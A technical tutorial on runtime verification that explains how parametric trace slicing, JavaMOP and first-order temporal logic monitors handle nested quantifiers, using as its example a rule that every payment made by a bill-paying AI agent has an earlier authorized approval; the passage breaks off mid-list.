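# Checking temporal rules that say "for every payment there exists an earlier approval": nested quantifiers over event data

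## Events with data, slices and quantifiers

Runtime verification checks a system against a written rule, either while the system runs or afterwards from its log. The program that does the checking is called a monitor. It gives no guarantee about unobserved runs, but it needs no model of the system's internals, so it suits systems that nobody can prove correct, including software agents built on language models.

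The running example is such an agent, one that pays a company's bills. Four kinds of event matter:

- approve(m,p): person m approves payment p.
- pay(p): the agent makes payment p.
- grant(m): person m gains the right to approve payments.
- revoke(m): person m loses that right.

An event is a named record that carries data values, such as an agent's tool call. The event pay(7) records the agent making payment number 7. A trace is the finite sequence of events observed so far, and a rule is a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates. A binding assigns values to a rule's variables, here m and p. For example, a binding can set p = 7, or both m = ana and p = 7.

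Most of the difficulty comes from the data. Havelund, introducing a survey of five formalisms for events with data, recalls that very early monitors observed only event names, for which finite state machines and regular expressions were enough. But checking names alone can cause false alarms. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a security rule that a program should not check its permission to access a file and then open that file, because an attacker can swap the file in between. In the trace access(f2), open(f1), access(f2), access(f1), a monitor that checks only names raises an alarm because an open follows an access. The alarm is false because the program opened f1 before checking it and never opened f2.

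### Once, since and always

Rules about order need temporal operators, symbols that let a formula refer to other positions in the trace. Three are enough for the payment example. An example trace has four events: grant(ana), approve(ana,7), revoke(ana), pay(7).

The formula ◆φ, read "once in the past φ", holds at a position if φ holds there or at some earlier position. On the trace above, ◆approve(ana,7) is false at the first event, becomes true at the second and stays true whatever events follow.

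A "since" formula, written φ S ψ, can become false after being true. In *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic*, Basin, Klaedtke and Müller define φ S ψ to hold at position i if ψ held at some position j no later than i, and φ has held at every position after j, up to and including i. The formula ¬revoke(m) S grant(m) therefore means that m received the right to approve at some point and nobody has revoked it since, so m still has it.

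| Position | Event | ◆approve(ana,7) | ¬revoke(ana) S grant(ana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant(ana) | false | true |
| 2 | approve(ana,7) | true | true |
| 3 | revoke(ana) | true | false |
| 4 | pay(7) | true | false |

"Once" is really a special case of "since", with a left-hand side that is always true: ◆φ means the same as true S φ.

The formula □φ, read "always φ", holds if φ holds at every position of the trace. The first two events above do not violate □¬revoke(ana), "nobody ever revokes Ana's right", but the third does, and no later event can change that. Most rules that people want to monitor start with □ because they are meant to hold at every moment.

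Both past operators count the present position as part of the past. This is harmless when each position holds one event, because a payment and its approval can't share a position. But the logic of Basin and colleagues lets several events share a time point, so an approval logged together with the payment would satisfy ◆approve(m,p). A rule writer who wants a strictly earlier approval has to put the operator for "at the previous position" before the ◆.

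### Slicing a trace

The operators described so far don't specify how to handle many files or payments at once. The most widely copied method for this is parametric trace slicing, which splits the trace into one piece per binding, discards the data, and checks each piece with an ordinary automaton that reads only event names. Grigore Roşu and Feng Chen of the University of Illinois described it in a technical report, *Parametric Trace Slicing and Monitoring* (2008), and presented it at a conference in 2009. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2012) gives the full account with proofs. Roşu and Chen also built the method into JavaMOP, a tool that generates monitors from rules and weaves them into Java programs. Earlier versions of JavaMOP could follow a slice only if its first event fixed the value of every variable, and the new method removed that restriction.

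The definition is short. Write τ for a trace, ε for the empty trace, θ for a binding, and e(θ′) for an event named e that carries the binding θ′. The slice of τ for θ, written τ↓θ, follows from two clauses:

- ε↓θ = ε
- (τ e(θ′))↓θ = (τ↓θ) e if θ′ ⊑ θ, and τ↓θ otherwise

Here θ′ ⊑ θ means that every assignment in θ′ also appears in θ. So if all of an event's assignments appear in θ, the slice for θ keeps the event's name without its data. Otherwise it drops the event.

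*Quantified Event Automata*, by Barringer, Falcone and colleagues, gives a small example in which the events open(f) and close(f) must alternate for any file f, starting with an open. As a regular expression over event names, the rule is (open.close)\*. The example trace is open(1).close(2).close(1).

For f = 1, the slice contains the first and third events but not close(2), because 2 is not 1. The result is open.close, which matches the expression. For f = 2, the slice contains only close, because the other two events are about file 1. This doesn't match, since the program closed a file that it had never opened. The trace as a whole therefore violates the rule, and the monitor can report that file 2 caused the violation.

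For each binding, a practical monitor stores only the state that the automaton would have reached after reading the slice, not the slice itself. In the file example, the automaton needs only three states: closed (where it starts), open, and error.

| Event | State stored for f = 1 | State stored for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| open(1) | open | no entry yet |
| close(2) | open | error |
| close(1) | closed | error |

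When an event arrives, the monitor looks up the entries in this table that include the event's binding and moves each of them one step, without going back over the trace. Barringer and colleagues attribute the efficiency of slicing to this direct lookup from event to state.

With more than one variable, an event may carry values for only some of them, so it can belong to several slices. In an example from Roşu and Chen, a program must not change a list v while stepping through it with an iterator i (an object that returns the elements one by one). In the trace create(v1,i1), next(i1), create(v1,i2), update(v1), next(i1), the event update(v1) has no iterator value, so it goes into the slices for both iterators. The slice for v1 and i1 is create, next, update, next, which is the forbidden pattern, while the slice for v1 and i2 is create, update, which is harmless.

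The monitor must also add the right entries to the table and start each in the right state. In a simplified version of another example from the same paper, a client may use a resource only after both have authenticated. First, an event authenticates client c1, and the monitor makes an entry for c1. Then another event authenticates resource r1. The monitor makes an entry for r1 and combines r1 with every compatible binding already in the table, which adds an entry for the pair r1 and c1. That pair can't begin in the automaton's initial state, because its slice already contains the client's authentication. So the monitor copies the state from the largest existing binding that the pair contains, here c1, and then applies the new event. Much of the paper's mathematics is devoted to proving that this largest binding always exists and that no slice receives the same event twice.

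Roşu and Chen measured JavaMOP on 15 benchmark programs. For the rule about changing a collection during iteration, the slowdown stayed below 10 percent on 11 of them. The worst case was the program bloat, which ran 569 percent slower under JavaMOP. Tracematches, the strongest rival tool at the time, slowed the same program by 19,194 percent. JavaMOP achieved its speed by using more memory. It used 147 megabytes on bloat, compared with 7.7 for Tracematches and 4.9 for the program on its own.

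Some of that overhead is unavoidable with any algorithm. To check that every key was authenticated before use, a monitor with no other information about the program must store every key ever authenticated, since any of them might be used later. Likewise, a monitor without information about future payments must store every approved payment, so its table may grow for as long as the agent runs.

Slicing is still used in tools such as PyMOP, which Shen and colleagues built for Python. PyMOP implements five versions of the algorithm, including JavaMOP's. They ran it on 290,133 unit tests from 1,463 open-source projects. The JavaMOP version was the fastest in 69.3 percent of the projects, although in 849 of them the four versions that work during a run all finished within two seconds of each other. PyMOP has helped find 121 bugs. The team reported 93 of these, and developers confirmed or fixed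 44 and rejected 12.

### From slices to quantifiers

The rule about keys resembles the payment rule. Roşu and Chen write it as Λk. □(use → ◆authenticate), where Λ marks k as the variable to slice on. They try it on a trace of eight events: authenticate(k1), authenticate(k3), use(k3), use(k2), authenticate(k2), use(k1), use(k2), use(k3). The slice for k3 is authenticate, use, use, and it passes. The slice for k2 is use, authenticate, use, and it fails at its first event because k2 has not yet been authenticated. The monitor reports the violation at that event.

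Barringer and colleagues read Λ as "for all", with slicing implicitly putting that quantifier on every variable. Roşu and Chen warn against this reading. Their method returns a separate verdict for each binding and leaves open how to combine them. A user may also write the pattern as a list of bad behaviours, so that a match means a violation. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because anyone who wants a single answer for the whole trace has to combine the verdicts, and the usual way is to reject the trace if any slice breaks the rule. Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, builds this "for all" into the definition, so that a trace passes if its slice passes for every binding that the trace gives rise to.

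If approvals carried only a payment number, the payment rule would have the same form as the key rule, and slicing on p would be enough to check it. But approve(m,p) also names a person, and the company doesn't care which person it is as long as there is one, so the rule needs a second quantifier.

A quantifier over event data says how many values of a variable must make a formula true. In the definition that Basin and colleagues use, ∃x φ ("there exists an x such that φ") holds at a position if some value, put in place of x, makes φ true at that position. Its counterpart ∀x φ ("for all x, φ") holds if every value does. The payment rule then becomes:

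□∀p (pay(p) → ∃m ◆approve(m,p))

The rule requires that at every moment, for every p, if the agent is making payment p, then some person m has approved p at some point. p can safely range over every possible payment number, because when the agent isn't making payment p, the condition pay(p) is false and the implication holds automatically.

The trace approve(ana,7), approve(ben,8), pay(7), pay(8) satisfies the rule. Ana approved payment 7 before the agent paid it at the third event, and Ben approved payment 8 before the agent paid it at the fourth. A value that makes a "there exists" claim true is called a witness, and here the two payments have different witnesses. If Ben's approval moves to the end, giving approve(ana,7), pay(7), pay(8), approve(ben,8), the rule fails at the third event because Ben approved payment 8 only after the agent paid it.

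In this formula, ∃m comes inside the rule, after ∀p and the arrow. Λ can appear only at the front, which Roşu and Chen call the main conceptual limitation of their approach. A monitor that simply slices on both m and p can give wrong answers on the payment rule. Quantified event automata, which Barringer and colleagues designed as an extension of slicing, allow "there exists".

All the quantifiers here range over data inside a single trace, not over whole traces as in hyperproperties, which are rules that compare several runs of a system.

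The short payment rule leaves out one thing that the company surely wants, which is that the approver had the right to approve. Adding it takes the "since" formula from earlier:

□∀p (pay(p) → ∃m ◆(approve(m,p) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S grant(m))))

The same witness m must now have approved the payment and have had the right when approving it. The trace grant(ana), revoke(ana), approve(ana,7), pay(7) satisfies the short rule but not the full rule, because Ana approved after losing her right. The trace grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7) also violates the full rule, because the right and the approval belong to different people.

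In the first table's trace, Ana approves payment 7 and loses her right to approve before the agent pays. The trace still satisfies the full rule because the "since" formula is inside the ◆, so it applies at the moment of approval, not payment. A company that wants a revocation to cancel approvals still waiting for payment needs a different formula.

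## Why slicing gives wrong answers when a rule needs a witness

To check the short payment rule by slicing, a rule writer removes the variables, leaving □(pay → ◆approve), and sets the monitor to slice on both m and p. In the trace approve(ana,7), pay(7), pay(8), Ana approved payment 7 and nobody approved payment 8, so a correct monitor reports only payment 8.

### A false alarm or a missed violation

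At the end of this trace, the table in Roşu and Chen's algorithm has four entries, one for each binding that an event carried and one for the empty binding, which is there from the start. It has no entry for the pair ana and 8, because p = 8 conflicts with the p = 7 in Ana's approval.

| Binding | Slice | □(pay → ◆approve) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no events | true |
| p = 7 | pay | false |
| p = 8 | pay | false |
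| m = ana, p = 7 | approve, pay | true |

The slice for p = 7 alone drops the event approve(ana,7), because that event also carries m = ana, which isn't part of the binding. The slice keeps only the payment, which then wrongly looks unapproved.

The algorithm computes a verdict each time it updates an entry, and Roşu and Chen's implementation prints an error message for any binding that violates the rule, even an incomplete one. On this trace, it prints a false alarm for p = 7 at the second event and a correct error for p = 8 at the third. Every approval names a person, so a slice for a payment number alone can never contain an approval. The monitor therefore reports an error for every payment, approved or not, so even its correct messages don't show which payments lack approval.

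Slicing drops the approval by design. Roşu and Chen call it crucial that a slice leave out events with more assignments than its own binding. In their example, a procedure acquires and releases several resources, and its begin and end events name no resource. The slice for the empty binding must contain only those begin and end events. Otherwise, it would mix the acquisitions and releases of different resources in one sequence.

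Reporting only on complete bindings, which give values to both m and p, removes the false alarm but also removes the report about payment 8. The only complete binding in the table is ana and 7, and its slice passes. A payment has a complete binding only if somebody approves it, and nobody approved payment 8. The monitor therefore misses payments that nobody approved, which the rule is meant to catch.

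The monitor does catch some late approvals. Suppose Ana approves payment 8 after the agent has paid it. The monitor then adds an entry for ana and 8, copies the error state from the entry for p = 8, and reports a violation. If nobody ever approves the payment, the monitor never reports the violation.

Complete bindings can cause false alarms too. In the trace approve(ana,7), pay(7), approve(ben,7), Ana approved the payment in time and Ben approved it afterwards, so the trace satisfies the rule. But in the slice for ben and 7, the payment comes before the only approval, so the monitor reports a violation.

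The rules in the previous section avoid this problem because some event in each violation contains every variable. The rule about lists and iterators has two variables, and its forbidden pattern starts with create(v,i), which contains both. The rule about clients and resources is closer to the payment rule, since it also forbids an action that lacks an earlier event, but its offending event, use(r,c), contains both the resource and the client. The event pay(8) doesn't include an approver, and when it violates the rule, there is no earlier approval of that payment to get one from.

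A company that controls its own event format could avoid this problem by requiring the agent to log pay(m,p), naming the approval it relies on. The rule would then become □(pay(m,p) → ◆approve(m,p)) for all m and p, which slicing would check correctly. The agent would supply the witness, and the monitor would only have to confirm it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the person from the approval event before slicing. Roşu and Chen call this step abstraction, distinguish it from slicing, and show that it can change the slices. In their example, a program creates a collection c1 from a map m1 and later updates the map. The slice for m1 contains only the update, because the creation event also names c1. If the monitor records only maps, the creation event no longer names c1, so the slice includes it. Likewise, with approve(7) in place of approve(ana,7), the slice for p = 7 becomes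 approve, pay, and the monitor gives the right answers for both payments.

Removing people's names from the events works for the short rule, that every payment has an earlier approval, because the approver's identity doesn't matter. It fails for the full rule, which also requires the approver to have held the right to approve. The trace grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7) violates the full rule because Ana approved payment 7 but only Ben held the right. Without names, the trace becomes grant, approve(7), pay(7), and a checker can't tell that the right and the approval belong to different people.

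### Which bindings JavaMOP reports on

JavaMOP lets the rule writer choose which bindings can raise failures. *An Overview of the MOP Runtime Verification Framework* (Meredith, Jin and colleagues, 2011) describes the modifiers for this, which go in front of a rule. The default, "any-binding", lets incomplete bindings raise failures. With "full-binding", a failure counts only if every variable has a value. The table compares the two modes on the short payment rule.

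| Trace | Correct answer | any-binding | full-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(ana,7), pay(7), pay(8) | payment 8 violates the rule | reports 7 and 8 | reports nothing |
| pay(8), approve(ana,8) | payment 8 violates the rule | reports 8 at once | reports ana and 8, one event late |
| approve(ana,7), pay(7), approve(ben,7) | no violation | reports 7, then ben and 7 | reports ben and 7 |

The name of another mode, "maximal-binding", suggests that it ignores any binding that a larger one contains. If so, it handles the first trace correctly, because the entry for ana and 7 overrides the one for 7, while the entry for 8 stands. But it still fails on the last trace, because no larger binding contains ben and 7.

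Another modifier, "connected", requires that an event in the trace link the values in a binding. Meredith and colleagues use it with full-binding in their main example, a rule that a program must not use an enumeration (an older kind of Java iterator) after changing the vector it came from. The rule needs both modifiers because its automaton fails if an enumeration is used before it is created, and some slices omit the creation. The slice for an enumeration alone contains its uses but not its creation, because the creation event also names the vector, so the automaton fails even on correct programs. Full-binding suppresses this false alarm. The slice for an enumeration and an unrelated vector also lacks the creation event, and "connected" suppresses the resulting false alarm.

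On the payment rule, the two modifiers together still miss payment 8, because no event links it to anybody. A rule writer can also use the keyword "creation" to mark certain events as the only ones that may start a new entry. Marking approve removes the false alarm for p = 7 in the first trace, since pay(7) can no longer start an entry. But pay(8) can't start one either, so the monitor again raises no alarm for payment 8.

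### Reading the rule as "for all"

A monitor could also check every combination of values it has seen. Barringer and colleagues define the derived domain of a variable as the set of values it takes in the trace's events. "For all m and all p" then covers every pair of values from the two derived domains, even if no single event contains both values.

The trace approve(ana,7), approve(ben,8), pay(7), pay(8) satisfies the payment rule. The derived domain of m is {ana, ben} and that of p is {7, 8}, which makes four pairs:

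| Pair | Slice | □(pay → ◆approve) |
|---|---|---|
| ana, 7 | approve, pay | true |
| ben, 8 | approve, pay | true |
| ben, 7 | pay | false |
| ana, 8 | pay | false |

Requiring every pair to pass rejects a correct trace because Ben did not approve a payment that Ana had already approved. This enforces the rule that everyone who ever approves anything must approve every payment.

Roşu and Chen's algorithm wouldn't build the pair ben and 7 on this trace, because Ben's only event also carries p = 8. But the full rule also uses grant(m), which names a person and not a payment. In the trace grant(ana), grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7), the algorithm combines m = ben with p = 7, and the resulting slice (grant, pay) fails. In full-binding mode, JavaMOP would therefore raise a false alarm whenever two people had the right to approve and only one of them used it. Adding "connected" would remove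 this alarm, but JavaMOP would then not report a payment that nobody approved.

The slices hold enough information for the right answer, but the monitor combines their verdicts incorrectly. In the table of four pairs, each payment has one person whose slice passes. In the earlier trace, where nobody approved payment 8, no person's slice passes for that payment. A monitor that checked whether each payment has at least one passing slice would be right in both cases.

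### Three shortcomings of slicing

Barringer and colleagues list this as one of three shortcomings of parametric trace slicing, and give for each a property that it can't express.

One limitation of slicing is that each event name can have only one list of variables. The monitor must match the 1 in open(1) to a specific variable, so a rule can't mention both open(f) and open(g). For example, a rule that no two philosophers may talk at the same time has to compare start(x) with start(y), but slicing on a single variable puts start(1) and start(2) in different slices, and neither slice shows a violation on its own. A rule that two different people must approve each large payment would have the same problem, because it needs both approve(m,p) and approve(n,p).

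Slicing also uses every variable, so each variable has a fixed value within a slice. In an auction where each bid on an item must be higher than the last, a slice should fix the item but let the amount vary. Slicing the trace bid(hat,1), bid(hat,10), bid(hat,5) on both variables gives three slices of one bid each, so no slice contains the drop from 10 to 5.

The remaining shortcoming is the one that affects the payment rule. Because every variable has an implicit "for all", a rule cannot use quantifier alternation, which means nesting a "for all" and a "there exists" so that one depends on the other. Barringer and colleagues illustrate alternation with an election rule under which every voter must belong to some party and rank all its candidates.

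### Which formulas slicing can check

These examples don't give a general test for whether slicing is safe for a given rule. Giles Reger and David Rydeheard worked on one in *From First-order Temporal Logic to Parametric Trace Slicing* (2015). The payment rule is written in first-order temporal logic, and they identify a fragment of that logic that slicing can handle.

Take a formula with all its quantifiers at the front, and write ψ for the part after them. A binding θ that gives every variable a value turns ψ into a statement about particular events. For ana and 7, the short payment rule mentions only approve(ana,7) and pay(7), so every other event is irrelevant to that binding. The formula is sliceable if, for every trace τ and every such binding θ,

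τ satisfies ψ under θ if and only if τ↓θ satisfies ψ under θ.

In other words, throwing away the irrelevant events never changes the answer. This condition applies to each binding separately. The quantifiers at the front then determine how to combine the answers, and they may include "there exists".

A formula is sliceable exactly when adding or deleting irrelevant events never changes its truth under a binding. This equivalent condition, proved as a lemma, is easier to use than the definition. If it holds, one can delete the irrelevant events one at a time until only the slice remains, without changing the answer. Conversely, if a formula is sliceable, it has the same truth value on a trace as on that trace's slice. Two traces that differ only in irrelevant events have the same slice, so the formula has the same truth value on both.

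So it is enough to check, for each operator, whether an extra irrelevant event could change the result. This leads to restrictions on how a formula may be written. The examples below use two more operators. The formula ◇φ, "eventually φ", is the future counterpart of ◆φ and holds if φ holds now or at some later position. The formula ○φ, "next φ", holds if φ holds at the next position. Each formula below breaks one restriction, and its truth value on the full trace differs from its truth value on the slice for ana and 7.

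| Formula | Full trace | On the full trace | Slice | On the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(approve → ○pay) | approve(ana,7), pay(8), pay(7) | false | approve, pay | true |
| ◇¬pay | pay(7), pay(8) | true | pay | false |
| approve | pay(8), approve(ana,7) | false | approve | true |

**No "next".** The first formula requires a payment immediately after the approval. In the full trace another payment comes between them, but slicing removes it and makes the two events adjacent. Banning "next" prevents this but is stricter than necessary. The formula □(approve → ○◇pay) requires only that a payment occur at some point after the approval, so irrelevant events don't affect it. It can be sliced safely, but a test that looks only at the operators rejects it because it contains "next".

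**Limits on negation.** Every irrelevant event makes ¬pay(7) true because it isn't payment 7. One such event can make the whole formula ◇¬pay true, but slicing removes it. Negation causes no errors where irrelevant events only have to avoid breaking a condition. For example, □(pay → ◆approve) contains a negation because the implication means "not pay, or approved earlier", and irrelevant events satisfy it because they aren't payments. Likewise, ¬revoke S grant in the full payment rule is safe because an unrelated payment between the grant and the approval doesn't revoke anything.

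**Limits on the start of the trace.** A formula with no temporal operator describes the first event, so approve(ana,7) is true only if the trace begins with Ana's approval. If an irrelevant event comes just before the approval, the formula is false on the full trace but true on the slice, because slicing removes that event and moves the approval to the front.

The payment rule, as written in the previous section, breaks the restriction that quantifiers may appear only at the top level, because ∃m comes after the arrow. Once p = 7 is fixed, m still has no value, and the slice for p = 7 omits the approvals that could supply one. This causes the false alarm described at the start of this section.

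Reger and Rydeheard's counterexample has the same difficulty:

∃x □(f(x) → ∃y ◇h(x,y))

For instance, let f(x) mean that person x receives a request, and h(x,y) that x answers with document y. The formula then means that some person eventually answers every request they receive, with some document. The variable x should range over people who appear in the trace, since anyone who never received a request would satisfy the condition trivially.

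The trace f(1), h(1,2) satisfies the formula, with x = 1 and y = 2. But the slice for x = 1 drops h(1,2) because it carries a value for y. Only f remains, so the request looks unanswered. By the lemma's test, slicing has dropped an event that changes the answer for x = 1.

Slicing on y as well requires moving ∃y to the front, which can change the rule's meaning because one document must then answer every request. On the endless trace f(1), h(1,1), f(1), h(1,2), and so on, person 1 answers every request, but each document appears only once, so no single y answers them all. On a finite trace, the move does not change the meaning, because the answer to the last request also comes after all the earlier requests.

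## Deciding which quantifiers a rule needs and where they must stand

A rule writer can find out whether slicing will work by first writing down exactly what would break the rule. This description is the rule's violation form, and it comes from negating the rule and simplifying the result. For the short payment rule, this takes three steps:

1. Negate the whole rule: ¬□∀p (pay(p) → ∃m ◆approve(m,p)).
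2. Push the negation inwards. "Not always" becomes "eventually not", "not for all" becomes "there is one for which not", and "not (A implies B)" becomes "A and not B". The result is ◇∃p (pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m ◆approve(m,p)).
3. Drop the ◇ and the ∃p at the front, which leaves pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m ◆approve(m,p).

The last formula is true wherever the agent makes a payment p that nobody has approved. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, describes MonPoly and its relatives, a family of monitors for first-order temporal logic that evaluate this violation form at every position and output the values that make it true. Dropping ∃p leaves p free (not bound by any quantifier), so the monitor can output payment 8 instead of reporting only that a violation occurred.

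### Bad patterns and missing witnesses

The thing to look for in a violation form is a "there exists" that remains under a negation. The rule about lists and iterators has none:

next(i) ∧ ◆(update(v) ∧ ◆create(v,i))

This describes a bad pattern in which each variable gets its value from an event. The monitor therefore builds an entry for the binding, and slicing suffices if the formula is sliceable, as defined in the previous section.

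A negation alone causes no problem. The key rule has the violation form use(k) ∧ ¬◆authenticate(k), which mentions a missing event, but k gets its value from the use of the key, which did happen. Reger and Rydeheard (2018), in *From Parametric Trace Slicing to Rule Systems*, give an example with two variables. After a sender s sends a message, every receiver r must acknowledge it before s sends another. A breach consists of two messages from s with no acknowledgement from r in between. The rule counts an object as a receiver only if it acknowledges something at some point in the trace, so r also gets its value from a real event. Both variables can be read as "for all" here because every receiver has to answer, whereas a payment needs only one approver.

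A "there exists" in the rule also doesn't settle which quantifiers the monitor needs. Basin and colleagues formalise an anti-fraud rule that no user may hold two mutually exclusive roles. Its formula contains ¬∃u, "there is no user u who holds both". Negating the rule cancels that negation, so a breach is a pattern in which some user holds both roles. Plain slicing still can't check the rule, because the event that assigns a role appears with two lists of variables, (u,r) and (u,r′). But the monitor doesn't have to search for a witness, and an automaton that allows several lists for the same event needs only "for all".

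In the payment rule, m occurs only under the negation, so the monitor has to establish that no value would do.

How often a rule needs "there exists" depends on its subject. Reger and Rydeheard call it a rarely used feature of quantified event automata, and their examples are about iterators, auctions and broadcasts. Rules about authorization seem to need it more. Basin and colleagues formalize three rules on hospital records that mention only the patient and don't need it. But their rules on approving reports and on authorizing large bank transactions both require some employee to have acted, without specifying which one.

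### Dropping the variable

If the violation form contains ¬∃m, the simplest fix is to remove m from the events, as in the previous section, where approve(ana,7) became approve(7). This is correct if ∃m can be moved inwards until it is directly in front of a single event.

The short payment rule does not need the quantifier ∃m. The formulas ∃m ◆approve(m,p) and ◆∃m approve(m,p) are equivalent, because both mean that some person approved p at an earlier position. And ∃m approve(m,p) is true exactly when somebody approves p, so an event that omits the approver's name can replace it. The bank rule requires some employee e to have authorized a large transaction t between 2 and 20 days before its execution. Here too the monitor can ignore e, because e occurs only in the event auth(e,t).

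∃m can move past ◆, past "or", into the right-hand side of a "since", and past any part of an "and" that doesn't mention m. Three things stop it:

- **An "and" with m on both sides.** The same person must then satisfy both parts.
- **An "always".** The same person must then satisfy the condition at every position.
- **A negation.** ∃m ¬◆object(m,p) means that somebody has not objected to payment p. Without the names it becomes ¬◆object(p), which means that nobody has objected.

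So counting how often m appears in a formula is only a rough test. In the example about objections, m appears in one event and still can't be dropped. A comparison can also make m necessary. If the approver must differ from the employee e who requested the payment, the condition m ≠ e links m to the request, even though the approval is the only event that contains m. A condition that can be checked from the approval event alone, such as m being on a fixed list, causes no difficulty, because the monitor can discard approvals by people who aren't on the list and then ignore the names on the rest.

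Moving ∃m past ◆ also assumes that m ranges over the same people at every position. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) includes this assumption in its definition of the logic, but not every formalism does. Barringer and colleagues point out that an earlier formalism, by Stolz, quantifies only over values in the current state. At the event pay(7), which contains no person, ∃m ◆approve(m,7) would then have no candidates for m, so the quantifier would have to come after the ◆.

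Some rule languages let the writer ignore a value without changing the events. Reger and Rydeheard write an underscore in its place. Their auction rule forbids listing an item twice, whatever the reserve price, so they write the second listing as list(i,_). In the automata of Barringer and colleagues, a writer can leave a variable unquantified, and it then takes a new value at each matching event.

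### Variables that join events

The full payment rule has the violation form

pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m ◆(approve(m,p) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S grant(m)))

Here ∃m can move past the ◆ but no further, because both sides of the "and" mention m. This makes m a joining variable, so the person who approved must be the person who held the right.

A rule from Basin and colleagues shows the error that dropping such a variable can cause. An employee may publish a report only if their manager approved it at most 10 days earlier. Because managing someone lasts for a period, the log records its start and end, and a "since" formula determines who manages whom, as it does for the right to approve. In their example, Alice begins managing Bob and Charlie on 1 January and stops managing Charlie on 15 January. On 9 March Alice approves report 248, and on 13 March Bob publishes it, which the rule allows. If Charlie had published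 it that day instead, a monitor that ignored the approver's name would accept the publication because the approval was four days old, although Alice had stopped managing Charlie nearly two months earlier.

A joining variable rules out plain slicing, but a monitor can still split the trace if it splits only on variables that are free in the violation form. Basin and colleagues do this to run several copies of a monitor in parallel. For a formula with a free variable x and a quantified variable y, the slice for x = 3 contains every event that could matter to x = 3, whatever the value of y, and the events keep their data. In the payment example, the slice for p = 8 would contain pay(8), every approval of payment 8 by anyone, and every grant and revocation, so no possible witness is missing. But the grants and revocations appear in every slice, and each slice still needs a monitor that handles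 quantifiers, because an automaton that reads only event names can't match people across events.

### One witness throughout or a new one each time

A joining variable needs a "there exists" quantifier, and the rule writer must decide where to put it. A prefix quantifier comes before the whole temporal rule, so its variable keeps the same value for the entire trace. If the quantifier is instead inside a temporal operator, it is called embedded, and its variable's value may change from one moment to the next.

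Suppose that payments have no numbers. The events pay(v) and approve(m,v) name only the payee v, and the company wants a fresh approval before each payment, meaning one given since the last payment to the same payee. Write ●φ for "φ held at the previous position", and let fresh(m,v) stand for

●(¬pay(v) S (approve(m,v) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S grant(m))))

In words, m approved a payment to v while holding the right to approve, and the agent has not paid v since. (This is stricter than matching approvals to payments one to one, because two approvals in a row cover only one payment.) The two versions of the rule are:

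- Embedded: □∀v (pay(v) → ∃m fresh(m,v))
- Prefix: ∀v ∃m □(pay(v) → fresh(m,v))

Now take the trace grant(ana), grant(ben), approve(ana,acme), pay(acme), approve(ben,acme), pay(acme).

| Payment | Fresh approval from Ana | Fresh approval from Ben |
|---|---|---|
| position 4 | yes | no |
| position 6 | no | yes |

The embedded rule requires at least one "yes" in every row, and every row has one. The prefix rule requires a column that contains only "yes". No column does, so the prefix rule fails even though both payments in the trace had a proper approval.

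The slices show the same thing. The slice for Ana and Acme is grant, approve, pay, pay, which fails at the second payment. The slice for Ben and Acme is grant, pay, approve, pay, which fails at the first. Requiring at least one passing slice per payment gave the right answers in the previous section. Requiring at least one passing slice per payee raises a false alarm here, because one slice now covers several payments.

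The prefix version is at least as strict as the embedded one, since a person who covers every payment also covers each of them. A company that checks the prefix version when it meant the embedded one gets false alarms but doesn't miss a breach. Sometimes the company does want the prefix version. If each supplier has one account manager who must approve every payment to it, the trace above is a real breach.

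When payments repeat, the two versions differ only if a witness can expire. If the company drops the demand for freshness and accepts any earlier approval by someone who held the right at the time, whoever approved before the first payment to Acme is a witness for all later ones too, because ◆ stays true once it has become true. Witnesses can expire if the rule demands freshness, sets a time limit such as the 10 days for reports, or requires that the approver still hold the right at the moment of payment. Under the last requirement, if Ana approves, the agent pays, Ana loses the right, Ben approves and the agent pays again, no single person is a witness for both payments.

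The embedded version is easier to check if the company doesn't need to know who held the right. The condition is then ●(¬pay(v) S approve(m,v)), and ∃m can move inward until it stands directly before approve(m,v). The monitor can then drop the name and slice the trace by payee alone. This gives approve, pay, approve, pay, which satisfies the embedded version. The prefix version still fails on this trace because neither Ana nor Ben gave a fresh approval for both payments.

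### Numbering the payments

If each payment has its own number, recorded in both the approval and the payment, prefix and embedded quantifiers give the same result. The trace becomes grant(ana), grant(ben), approve(ana,1), pay(1), approve(ben,2), pay(2). With ∀p∃m at the front, the witness for m is Ana for payment 1 and Ben for payment 2.

This works for any condition on m and p, including one that can expire. Let ψ(m,p) be such a condition, and suppose that the agent makes payment p only at position k. At every other position pay(p) is false, so pay(p) → ψ(m,p) holds there whoever m is. Therefore ∃m □(pay(p) → ψ(m,p)) and □(pay(p) → ∃m ψ(m,p)) are both true exactly when some m satisfies ψ at position k. Quantifiers at the front can pick out the moment of payment by the payment's number, which they could not do by the payee's name.

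If the agent never makes payment p, the embedded version is true automatically. The prefix version is also true if at least one m exists, since any m will do. Ordinary first-order logic guarantees that one exists by requiring a non-empty domain. Quantified event automata don't, because they take the possible values of m from the trace, and "there exists" is false when the trace contains none.

This never matters in the full payment rule. A payment number can enter the trace through an approval, which names a person, or through a payment, and a payment made before any person has appeared in the trace is a real breach. It can matter if the rule also uses an event invoice(p), which names no person. After the single event invoice(7), the agent has paid nothing, so the embedded version holds. The prefix version fails because the trace contains no person to use as m, and this false alarm lasts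 until the first person appears. Unique numbers therefore make the two versions equivalent provided that the trace already contains a possible approver.

The monitor also relies on the numbers being unique. A separate rule that the agent must not make the same payment twice can check this. Slicing on p is enough to check that rule, since a breach is a slice with two payments in it. If the agent reuses a number, the prefix version again tends to raise false alarms rather than miss violations.

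### The order of the quantifiers

When a rule has several quantifiers, their order matters too. Suppose payments come with documents, and company policy says "approvers must read every attached document". This sentence has at least three meanings. Let attach(d,p) mean that someone attaches document d to payment p, and read(m,d) that person m reads document d.

- **Each approver reads everything.** Whoever approves p must have read every document attached to it.
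- **One approver reads everything:** □∀p (pay(p) → ∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ∀d (◆attach(d,p) → ◆read(m,d))))
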